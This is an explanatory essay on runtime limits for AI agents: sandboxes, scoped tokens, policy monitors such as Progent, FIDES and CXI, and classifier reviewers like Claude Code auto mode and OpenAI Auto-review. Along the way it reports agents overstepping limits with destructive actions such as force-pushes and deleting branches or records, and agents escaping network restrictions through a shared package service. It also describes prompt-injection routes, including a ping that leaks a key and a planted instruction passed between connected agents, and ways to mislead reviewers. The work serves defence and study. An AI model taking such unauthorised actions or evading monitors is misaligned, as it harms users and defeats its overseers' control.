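A sandbox works at the operating system level. It intercepts each request a running command makes, such as opening a file or connecting to a network address, and checks it against a list of allowed paths and addresses. Allowed requests go through, and the rest return an error.

Limits enforced by the operating system can block actions that a check on the agent's tool calls would miss. Suppose the maintenance agent proposes running a script called `cleanup.sh`. A check on the tool call receives only the script's name, which looks harmless. If the script then tries to delete `old_exports`, a sandbox that allows writing only to the temporary folder will stop it. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo et al., 2026) proposes an operating-system backstop because checks on tool calls don't restrict what a tool's child processes do afterwards.

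The disadvantage of a sandbox is its coarseness. The operating system can distinguish one directory from another, but it cannot identify a billing record or determine what the administrator meant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this the semantic gap. People write policies about customers, secrets and approvals, but the software enforces them as rules about files and network connections.

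A scoped credential limits what the agent can do on other people's systems, which the company's own sandbox cannot control. A program presents a credential, such as an access token, to show a service that it may act. The service checks whether the token covers the requested operation on that object at that time, then carries out the request or refuses it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, trace the idea to capability systems, in which a protected token names both an object and the operations its holder may perform on it. The holder can pass on a narrower version, and in some designs the token expires or its issuer can revoke it. For example, a customer-service agent could receive a token that permits refunds on one customer's account and expires when the chat ends. The payment service would refuse if the agent tried to refund anyone else, and a thief who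 stole the token could do little with it.

### Rules over tool names and arguments

Many limits depend on the details of a tool call. For example, an agent may be allowed to email the user's manager but not a stranger. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy language for such rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum value or a list of permitted recipients.

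The monitor checks the tool's name and arguments against the rules that forbid calls, then against the rules that allow them. If no rule matches, it blocks the call. It normally returns the reason for a block, so the agent can look for another way to finish the task. The check uses no language model, and the same call under the same policy always gets the same result. General policy languages such as Cedar, which companies already use for human users and ordinary software, also deny by default.

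Writing a policy by hand for every request would take too long, so Progent has a language model draft one from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. Progent enforces the policy deterministically, but the model may draft different policies for the same request.

### A refund policy in operation

Suppose that a shop's customer-service agent may refund only the current customer's orders, up to $100 each and $500 a day. The shop's developer turns this into a rule:

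```
allow refund(order, amount) when
    order belongs to the customer logged in to this chat
    and 0 < amount <= 100
    and refunded_today + amount <= 500
otherwise block
```

Only the second condition can be checked from the arguments and fixed numbers alone. For the first, the monitor must take the customer's identity from the login record. If it took the identity from the conversation, anyone could claim to be someone else. For the third, the monitor has to keep a running total. The total stands at $370 when the agent proposes four refunds, in this order:

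| Proposed refund | Customer's own order? | $100 or less? | Day's total if paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 for headphones | No | Yes | $400 | Blocked |
| $120 for a chair | Yes | No | $490 | Blocked |
| $45 for a kettle | Yes | Yes | $415 | Paid |
| $90 for a lamp | Yes | Yes | $505 | Blocked |

The headphones belong to the customer's sister, and the agent accepted the customer's word that this was all right. The chair costs more than the agent is allowed to refund. In both cases the rule works as the shop intended, and would do so no matter how persuasive the customer was.

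The kettle refund meets every condition of the rule but is still wrong, because the kettle had already arrived. The agent treated the parcel as lost because the carrier's data was a day late and the tracking page showed no delivery. The rule checks ownership, amount and total, but not whether the shop owes the customer any money. The mistaken refund also led the monitor to block the next request, a refund for a lamp that really did arrive broken. Without the kettle refund, the total would have been $460 and the monitor would have allowed the lamp refund.

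The developer could add a condition that the shipping database must list the parcel as lost. This would stop an agent that had misread the database. It would not help if the database relied on the same late data, because the monitor would then make the same error as the agent. Whatever causes the agent's error, the rule still limits losses to $100 per refund and $500 per day.

### Labels that follow the data

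The rules so far apply to a call regardless of what led to it. Under information-flow control, whether a call is allowed also depends on where the data behind it came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system of this kind that defends against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads.

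Every piece of data in FIDES carries two labels. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions from every source. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both.

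Before each tool call, the monitor checks the labels on the call and its arguments. It applies two main rules. An action with real consequences is allowed only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. A message can be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. For example, suppose a user asks for a summary of recent emails, and one of them contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The model may well try to follow the instruction, but reading that email has made its context untrusted, so the monitor blocks the call.

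Applied simply, this would stop the agent from doing much after it read its first email. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text out of the main model's context and stores it in variables, which the model can pass to a tool without reading them. If the agent has to check three emails for a meeting request, it can send them to a second, isolated model that has no tools and can be restricted to answering yes or no. The main model reads only that answer, which an attacker could make false but which is too short to contain an instruction. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and names into another variable, which the main model passes to the calendar without reading it.

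Labels record where data came from and who may read it, not whether it is true. The maintenance agent inferred that `old_exports` was junk from modification dates, which come from the company's own file system and would normally count as trusted. The deletion would satisfy both rules. In a similar case from Costa and colleagues' tests, an agent was asked to change a bank password if there had been a suspicious transaction. It judged a large payment suspicious from its amount, without opening the variable that described the payment's purpose, and changed the password. The monitor allowed the change because everything the agent had read was trusted.

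### Permission for one exact action

A rule or a token usually covers a range of actions. CXI, the system presented in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), ties each permission to a single action. It makes an exact record of the proposed action, including the tool, every argument, the state of the files it would change and the policy version. It then verifies that each sensitive argument comes from a source entitled to set it, that a trusted check has approved the exact effect, and that the action is allowed now and its permission has not been used. If all these conditions hold, CXI uses up the one-time permission and runs the action. Any change to the record after approval invalidates the permission.

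CXI checks each argument in a call separately instead of applying one label to the whole call. For example, a log from an automated test may be used to supply the path of the file that failed, once a trusted program has checked that the path is valid, but not to determine which tool to run. If the log contains the word "approved", CXI treats it as text, not as an approval. In one adversarial test, models proposed an unauthorised value in 196 of 300 cases, and none was executed.

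For the shop, permission to refund $45 on the kettle would not cover a $54 refund or a second payment after a network error, but it would still cover the mistaken refund. Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, designed a similar one-use grant for financial transfers. They state that a valid grant does not establish that the evidence behind it is true or that the request matches what the person wanted.

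### Where hard limits break

The monitor would enforce the shop's rule exactly as written, including several mistakes that are easy to miss. The shop might have meant "up to $100 each" to apply to each order, but the rule caps each refund, so on a quiet day the agent could refund the $120 chair as $100 and then $20. It could also refund $100 for the $45 kettle, or refund the kettle twice, because no condition compares the refund with the price or with earlier refunds. The shop might also have meant the $500 limit to apply to each customer.

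*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats matching a written policy to its author's intention as an open research problem. Ideally, the two would lead to the same decision in every situation the agent could reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the intention is expressed in ordinary language, with words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" whose meaning depends on context. A language model can translate the intention into rules, but the rules are then only as reliable as the translation. Specialists also make mistakes when writing policies. Santos-Grueiro's audit of the policies written for CXI's own evaluation, which covered 24 kinds of action, initially found 18 gaps, nine of them serious. In some, the policy treated content that could change a program's behaviour as plain data.

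A policy can also be right at the start and wrong an hour later. The maintenance agent may discover that the disk is full because of a runaway log outside the temporary folder, and it then needs a permission that nobody expected. Progent lets a language model propose changes to the policy as the task unfolds. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the new policy P′ with the old policy P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

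A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked. Any other change needs approval. In tests, 6% of the proposed changes did. The solver can prove that a policy has grown, but not that it should have. A legitimate to-do list and a planted instruction can both lead to a request for one more tool, and somebody or something has to tell them apart.

Other failures come from routes that the monitor does not cover. Claude Code once required approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for `ping`, which tests a network connection. An attacker could hide instructions in a code file to make the agent read a secret key and ping an address containing the key. Looking up the address would send the key to the attacker. In the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, agents bypassed their network restrictions through a shared package service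 that could make outside requests for them.

Agents that are secure separately can also be insecure together. CaMeL, a design related to FIDES, has one model write the whole plan as a program from the user's request alone, so text that the agent reads later cannot add steps. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked three connected CaMeL agents to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The coordinating agent never read the instruction, but it pasted the summary containing it into a message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers' remedy keeps the labels attached when data passes between agents. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL,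 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the labels preserved.

Finally, the enforcing software can have bugs. Suppose the shop's total stands at $420 and two chats each propose a $60 refund at the same moment. If the monitor checks both refunds against the total before adding either one, both pass and the total reaches $540. To prevent this, the monitor has to check and update the total in one indivisible step. Wu and colleagues tested their software for this kind of fault in 100 trials, each with 32 simultaneous attempts to use a single grant. Exactly one attempt succeeded in every trial. Dobrin and Chmiel used automated proof tools to verify that their monitor's decision function denies requests when something fails, but such a proof doesn't cover the policy or the machine the function runs on.

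Some security researchers expect a sufficiently capable agent to find any flaws that remain in the monitor restricting it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that the model is a potential attacker of the monitor, but argues that recent escapes resulted from incomplete implementations and do not show that containment is impossible. It also argues that people can analyse explicit rules and tighten them safely, since a narrower policy never permits anything the wider one excluded. Training offers no such assurance, because fixing one behaviour can make another worse. But the argument assumes that the enforcement keeps working, and a very capable agent would attack the enforcement itself. The paper therefore makes a stronger case for building better monitors than for relying on them against every agent.

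### What hard limits cost

Researchers have tested most of these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks in which some material contains planted instructions. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o, now an old model. The table compares an ordinary agent, the same agent with label checks, and FIDES, which also hides untrusted text in variables. It shows the percentage of tasks each completed when there was no attack.

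| | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful injections | 152 | 0 | 0 |
| Office tasks | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel tasks | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking tasks | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack tasks | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The zeros are less impressive than they look, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, while a real company would have to guess which fields an attacker might use. Some of the lost usefulness came from GPT-4o's difficulty in handling variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise found that their system tended to sacrifice less usefulness as models improved. The rest of the loss comes from the policy itself. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions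 in a file, such as to pay a bill, but the policy forbids payments that an untrusted file has influenced, so even a better model can't complete these tasks without breaking the rule.

Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% while keeping task completion close to that of an unprotected agent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those the task needed. Progent checks whether a policy allows each tool call, but not what prompted the call, so an agent may read a bill and pay it if the policy allows that payment. This leniency reduces security. The tests automatically approved every expansion of the policy, so an attacker could sometimes gain the necessary permission through a planted instruction. When a person reviewed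 the policies, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell to zero.

CXI's results show the difference between safety and success more clearly. In 400 attempts at coding tasks, it executed no unauthorised action, and the agent completed 231 tasks safely. In 73 attempts the software could not parse the model's output, and in 61 CXI did not authorise the proposed change. In the other 35, about 13% of the 266 authorised attempts, CXI ran the action and the task failed even though every check had passed, as with the kettle refund.

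*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect of hard limits is measured more fairly by how often an agent has to ask a person for approval. Hard policies can reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but that figure compares them with an unprotected agent that may do anything. In practice, many companies would make that agent ask before each consequential action. Even basic label checks reduced the number of requests by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks, because the agent needed approval only for actions that the policy could not clear.

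Their own agent, Prudentia, is told the policy and plans around it. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten things to do, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten calls. Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than FIDES. These counts come from runs without attacks and assume the user would approve every blocked call in a task the agent went on to complete.

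## How people and classifiers judge actions one at a time

Most of the systems in the previous section ask a person when their rules cannot clear an action. Progent asks for approval before it widens a policy, and Prudentia asks the user to vouch for an email. Asking a person is a case-by-case check, a restriction in which a person or a model judges each proposed action. How much safety it adds depends on how well people judge these requests, and on whether a second model can judge them better.

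### Why fixed rules leave some actions undecided

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to clean up old branches. A branch is a separate line of work in a code project, and copies can exist on the programmer's machine and on a server the whole team shares. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks those whose names match a pattern, and proposes deleting them. The command is right if the programmer meant the server's branches, but wrong if they meant only the local copies. A rule over tool names and arguments cannot separate the two cases because the command is identical in both. The cases differ in what the programmer authorized, and the only record of that is a short request in ordinary English.

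The team could forbid the command, but this would also stop a programmer who does want the branches deleted. Hard limits work well for actions that hardly anyone wants, but much less well for routine actions that are occasionally disastrous. In practice companies use both hard limits and case-by-case checks. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes two hard limits on network access for the company's own coding agents, a list of expected sites they may reach and a list of sites they may not. A request to reach an unfamiliar site needs case-by-case approval.

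A case-by-case check, unlike a hard limit, can take the user's wishes into account, so it can also misjudge them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's version of such a check "sacrifices determinism for expressivity".

People sometimes disagree about what answer a check should give. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by risk, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Some of any check's measured errors will therefore be on actions about which careful people would disagree.

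### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by the time of Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes much of this high rate to approval fatigue, in which people who face a stream of requests stop paying close attention. The rate alone doesn't prove fatigue, since most of the commands were probably harmless. Users still rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, though a plan contains more to disagree with than a routine command does.

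*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence from a survey of 203 developers, which covered seven types of agent action. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figures for individual types ranged from 21%, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, to 36%, for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were only slightly more careful about its actions, with 61% often approving at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The figure was higher among developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each developer used agents. The answers are self-reports from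 volunteers, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general. But the survey provides no evidence that warnings about risk will make people read the approval prompts.

Reading approval prompts might not help much, because a prompt usually shows a command and not what the command will do. Approving `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever the script contains. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, uninformative prompts like this contributed to 31 reports of harm to files. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent's actions to go through automatically.

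Many users do the same. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of people at OpenAI let their agents run any command beginning with `python` outside the sandbox. One settings file always allowed a command that starts a second agent in "yolo" mode, which has no checks.

Adding approval prompts can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* compares a check that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. The second shows the person more actions, but by the three-hundredth harmless request they are likely to approve a malicious one without noticing. Something similar happens when people review agents' finished code. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), 65% of the reviewers whose approval rate had changed noticeably were approving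 more than before.

### One command through auto mode

Auto mode, a setting in Claude Code, gives most of these decisions to a classifier, a second model that labels each action "allow" or "block". Anthropic lists four causes of dangerous actions and designed auto mode mainly to catch two of them, overeagerness and honest mistakes. The command to delete the team's branches passes through three tiers.

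The first tier is a set of fixed rules. They allow tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and any commands the user has chosen to always allow. The built-in list doesn't include deleting branches. Auto mode suspends any user rule that allows every shell command, because such a rule would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

The second tier allows the agent to edit files inside the project folder, where version control lets people review the changes. The deletion is a shell command that affects a server, so it goes to the third tier, the classifier.

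The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the command, the command runs. Here it would flag the deletion, so the same text would go to the second stage with an instruction to reason carefully. The classifier then compares the action with more than twenty kinds of prohibited action, looks for an exception, and then considers what the user authorised. Deleting shared branches is destructive and hard to reverse, and no exception covers it. The programmer asked for a clean-up but never mentioned the server. The classifier's instructions treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so the classifier blocks the command.

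Claude then receives the refusal, the reason for it, and an instruction to find a safer way to proceed rather than work around the block. It might delete only the local copies, or ask which branches the programmer meant. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code hands the decisions back to the user, or stops if no user is present.

### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's own messages, its reasoning and all tool results.

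Anthropic removes the agent's words so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. An agent might claim, mistakenly or dishonestly, that the branches are certainly its own or that the user has implicitly approved the deletion. Anthropic also removes tool results because they can contain planted instructions. If a file contains instructions to send the project's passwords to an outside address, the classifier never reads them. It can still tell that the action is unauthorized because the user never asked the agent to send passwords anywhere.

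Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. When it received the agent's messages and the tool results as well, it did worse on a set of overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Because so much is removed, the classifier often can't tell where a detail came from. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. Similarly, if the agent wrote `cleanup.sh` earlier in the session, the classifier has the script's contents, because writing the file was a tool call. If the script was already on the disk, its contents would reach the agent only as a tool result, which the classifier doesn't see. Anthropic has since given the classifier some context, such as whether a code repository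 is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

### Error rates in March 2026

Two rates measure how well such a check works: the miss rate, which is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and the false-block rate, which is the share of harmless actions it stops. In March 2026, Anthropic published both rates for auto mode, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier. Anthropic ran or commissioned all the studies of auto mode described here, and OpenAI likewise measured its own system.

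| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first has flagged, so it can release actions but cannot catch any that the first stage missed. The figures imply that it released about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage had stopped, and about 11% of the overeager ones. This tradeoff is good if dangerous actions are rare. Suppose that one action in a thousand is dangerous, and that the two stages together miss 17% of the dangerous actions and block 0.4% of the harmless ones. In 10,000 actions, they would block about eight dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones, so five blocks in six would be mistakes. Users can tolerate this because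 the agent usually needs only one retry after a mistaken block. The first stage alone would block about 850 harmless actions.

The 17% is the most important figure in the table and the least certain. It represents about nine misses in 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from roughly 8% to 30%. The sample is small because each case required Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to notice, either an employee who refused the action at the time or someone who flagged it later. The miss rate for overeager actions that nobody noticed could be quite different. The synthetic leaks are far more numerous, but Anthropic generated them for the test, and they all concern one kind of harm.

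In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook a vague request for consent. One user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of code changes awaiting review), and Claude proposed a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. The request could be read to include a force-push, but the user had not mentioned one, and the classifier treated the request as permission. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering later actions too.

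Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but each change did more harm than good. People rarely spell out every step they want, so a check that accepted only explicit permission would block much of the work they had asked for, while one that infers permission will sometimes infer permission they never gave. Anthropic therefore calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off permission prompts, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reads each prompt carefully.

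### How people compare

Few people seem to read each permission prompt carefully. For its August 2026 study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and the testers caught very few of those it missed.

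The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This is more direct evidence of approval fatigue than the overall approval rates, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

With more than a thousand testers, chance cannot account for the gap between 13.6% and 89%. It is less clear how far the 13.6% applies to ordinary work. The testers had no code to lose and could reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment mattered, so an engineer working on a live customer database might well do better. The study also measured only dangerous commands, so a check that refused everything would have scored 100%. The evidence that auto mode doesn't refuse everything comes from the separate March figures.

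Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from accounts that allow Anthropic to use their data, and the company's safety systems had already flagged them. A model graded them for serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The model found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

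This is weaker evidence than the experiment, even though the harm was real. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they were doing. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose, for example, that each mode had 10,000 sessions, 12 of which involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 190 manual sessions and 500 auto mode sessions, including all 12 harmful ones in each mode, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes were equally safe. Nobody can rule this out without knowing how often the systems flagged sessions in each mode.

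Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on the separate set suggests that Anthropic's changes generalized beyond the examples it had been given.

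Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The rule is not quite a hard limit, because a model still decides whether a command is forbidden. A sandbox without network access would stop the leak even if the model misjudged the command.

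### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex reverses the order in which the two kinds of restriction apply. Its agent can do whatever its sandbox permits without review, but must request approval to go beyond that. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the setting that sends these requests to a second agent instead of the user. The documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same.

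Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them. Auto-review examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions instead of three.

The two companies' reviewers work from different information. Neither sees the agent's private reasoning, but OpenAI's sees the agent's messages to the user and its tool results, and can run read-only checks, such as finding out who owns job abc123 before approving the cancellation. But planted text and the agent's own mistaken account of the situation can also reach it, and testers at OpenAI did find ways to mislead it into approving commands. OpenAI's reviewer never sees actions inside the sandbox, so a destructive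 command there would run unexamined, whereas auto mode normally sends shell commands to its classifier wherever they act.

In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate for prompt injections falls to 90.2% when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to need blocking. Anthropic's auto mode caught about 83% of the overeager actions in its own test, but those came from real sessions, so the difference doesn't show that Auto-review is better.

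Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. This suggests a false-block rate below 1%, but the estimate assumes that the actions users approved were harmless. If people approve almost everything, Auto-review may have been right to deny some of the remaining 0.9%.

These figures describe the April 2026 version, which ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI has since changed the system. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (2026) notes that a release on 5 August brought safer defaults for models with strong hacking skills. In October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026), OpenAI said that Auto-review, which is mandatory when its own staff use Codex, now also blocks attempts to disable its monitoring of agents.

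The one direct comparison between the two products concerns prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned it from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each on versions from July 2026. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Ten repeats of one scenario are closer to one test than to ten. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 4%, compared with about 0.4% if all 720 attempts do. The attackers had also tuned their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show how well auto mode would resist attacks designed for the newer models.

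GPT-5.6 Sol fell for 5.8% of the attacks with Auto-review and 19.0% with neither a sandbox nor a reviewer. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the 5.8% may be out of date. The Claude models fell for an average of only 0.09% with auto mode switched off. Nearly all of their resistance in this test came from the models themselves, which left the classifier almost nothing to stop.

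## How an agent with sincere false beliefs passes alignment checks and can still be stopped

A model that resists nearly every planted instruction can still delete the billing records, because nobody has to trick it. It only has to be wrong about what `old_exports` contains. Mistakes like this are the main reason to treat runtime restriction as more than a spare for imperfect training. The argument has five steps:

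1. What an agent does depends on its aims and its beliefs together.
2. Alignment checks test its aims.
3. An agent with good aims and a false belief can therefore pass them.
4. In real use, the false belief can lead the agent to do as much damage as a malicious agent would.
5. A limit that takes no account of the agent's beliefs can still stop the action.

### Same aims, different beliefs

Suppose the maintenance agent wants what the administrator wants, which is more free space and no lost records. With those same aims, it deletes `old_exports` if it believes the directory is a leftover test copy, and keeps it if it believes the directory holds the only billing records. An agent that wants to damage the company deletes the directory if it knows about the billing records, and has no reason to delete it if it thinks the directory is a test copy. A company that finds the directory gone can't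 tell from the deletion alone whether the agent's aims or its beliefs were at fault.

Alignment checks separate an agent's aims from its beliefs by holding the beliefs fixed. As in the experiment with Alex, a scenario test supplies the facts, so a bad choice points to a bad aim. But the test can't measure how well the agent finds facts for itself.

Testers could run the opposite experiment by hiding valuable records behind a misleading directory name and counting how often a well-meaning agent deletes them. This would measure how carefully the agent checks its facts, though only for the kinds of misleading name the testers thought of. The risk is worth testing for because helpful agents cause harm without any attacker when they run into ordinary errors, as *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) documents.

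### Apples and oranges

*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* uses an example to separate two readings of "what H wants", a phrase in Christiano's definition of alignment in which H is the operator. An assistant goes to the store to buy apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. On the *de re* reading, "what H wants" means the oranges, which the assistant isn't trying to get. On the *de dicto* reading, it means whatever H turns out to want, which the assistant is trying to provide. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, so he counts buying the apples as aligned behaviour.

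Christiano lists several errors that an aligned assistant can make, and most have a direct counterpart on the company's servers. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, as when the maintenance agent takes "the servers" to include one that another department owns. It may know too little about the world to notice a side effect, as when it deletes the only copy of the billing records. Or it may notice the side effect but not realise that H would mind. For example, the agent might know that it is deleting old invoices but not that the company must keep them for its auditors. Christiano also includes an assistant that builds an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. A maintenance agent could make a similar mistake by writing a second agent to handle future clean-ups and giving it a badly chosen goal.

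A well-meaning agent won't always avoid these errors by asking. Christiano says an aligned AI would try to find out what H wants, but it would decide whether to ask about apples and oranges from its best guesses about how much the choice matters, how likely it already is to be right and how annoying the question would be. Any of these guesses can be wrong. He gives the example of an AI that doesn't understand when it may interrupt H, and so avoids questions it should have asked. The maintenance agent's problem is simpler, because it is sure that `old_exports` is a test copy and so sees no reason to ask.

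### Why tests for lying also pass the agent

After the deletion, the agent will probably tell the administrator that it has removed an old test copy. This is false, but a test for lying won't flag it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's own belief, intending the listener to accept it as true. The benchmark pressures a model to say something false, for instance in a press statement, and separately asks it about the same fact three times without pressure. If the answers given without pressure are consistent, they count as the model's belief. The benchmark scores honesty by comparing the statement with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth. The maintenance agent's report would count as honest, and the belief behind it as inaccurate.

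Accuracy and honesty scores can move in opposite directions. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). The models are now old, and developers have since changed how they train for honesty, so the honesty result is weak evidence about current systems. The accuracy result covers public facts, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which a larger model is more likely to have learned in training. A larger model could still have false beliefs about what one company keeps in `old_exports`, because no public text records it.

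Newer lie detectors read the model's internal activations, but they look for the same mismatch. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, train such detectors to find "knowing falsehoods", which are statements that the model believes to be false. By their definition, a knowing falsehood can even be true, if the model was wrong to disbelieve it. They attribute a belief to a model if any of three conditions holds:

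- The text in front of the model contains clear evidence for it, such as the result of a tool call.
- The model states it when nothing gives it a reason to say otherwise.
- The model could not have done well in training without learning it.

The maintenance agent has read no file that mentions the billing records, so none of these conditions makes its report a knowing falsehood. If it had read a long directory listing but overlooked a line that identified the records, the first condition would count it as believing what the line said. The definition would then class a careless mistake as a knowing falsehood.

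### What the mistake costs

A calculation shows how an agent with good aims and high confidence can adopt a bad policy. Suppose that deleting a test copy is worth 10 points to the company and deleting live data is worth −1,000. Asking the administrator first is worth 8 whatever the answer, which is less than 10 because someone has to stop and reply. The agent's aims are perfect in that it values each outcome exactly as the company does.

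If p is the agent's confidence that the directory is a test copy, it expects deletion to be worth

10p − 1,000(1 − p).

The expected score from deleting exceeds 8 when p is greater than 1,008/1,010, or about 99.8%. The agent is therefore cautious, and would ask if it were 99% confident. But after checking the modification dates and the directory's name, it is 99.9% confident. It expects 8.99 points from deleting and 8 from asking, so it deletes.

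The merit of this policy depends on how often the agent is wrong when it is this confident. Its confidence implies one error in a thousand. If the real rate is 2%, then in 1,000 such cases the agent would gain 9,800 points by deleting 980 test copies and lose 20,000 by deleting 20 live directories, for an average of −10.2 points per case.

| How often the agent is wrong | Average result if it deletes | Average result if it must ask | Gain from having to ask |
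|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.99 | 8 | −0.99 |
| 0.2% | 7.98 | 8 | 0.02 |
| 0.5% | 4.95 | 8 | 3.05 |
| 1% | −0.10 | 8 | 8.10 |
| 2% | −10.20 | 8 | 18.20 |

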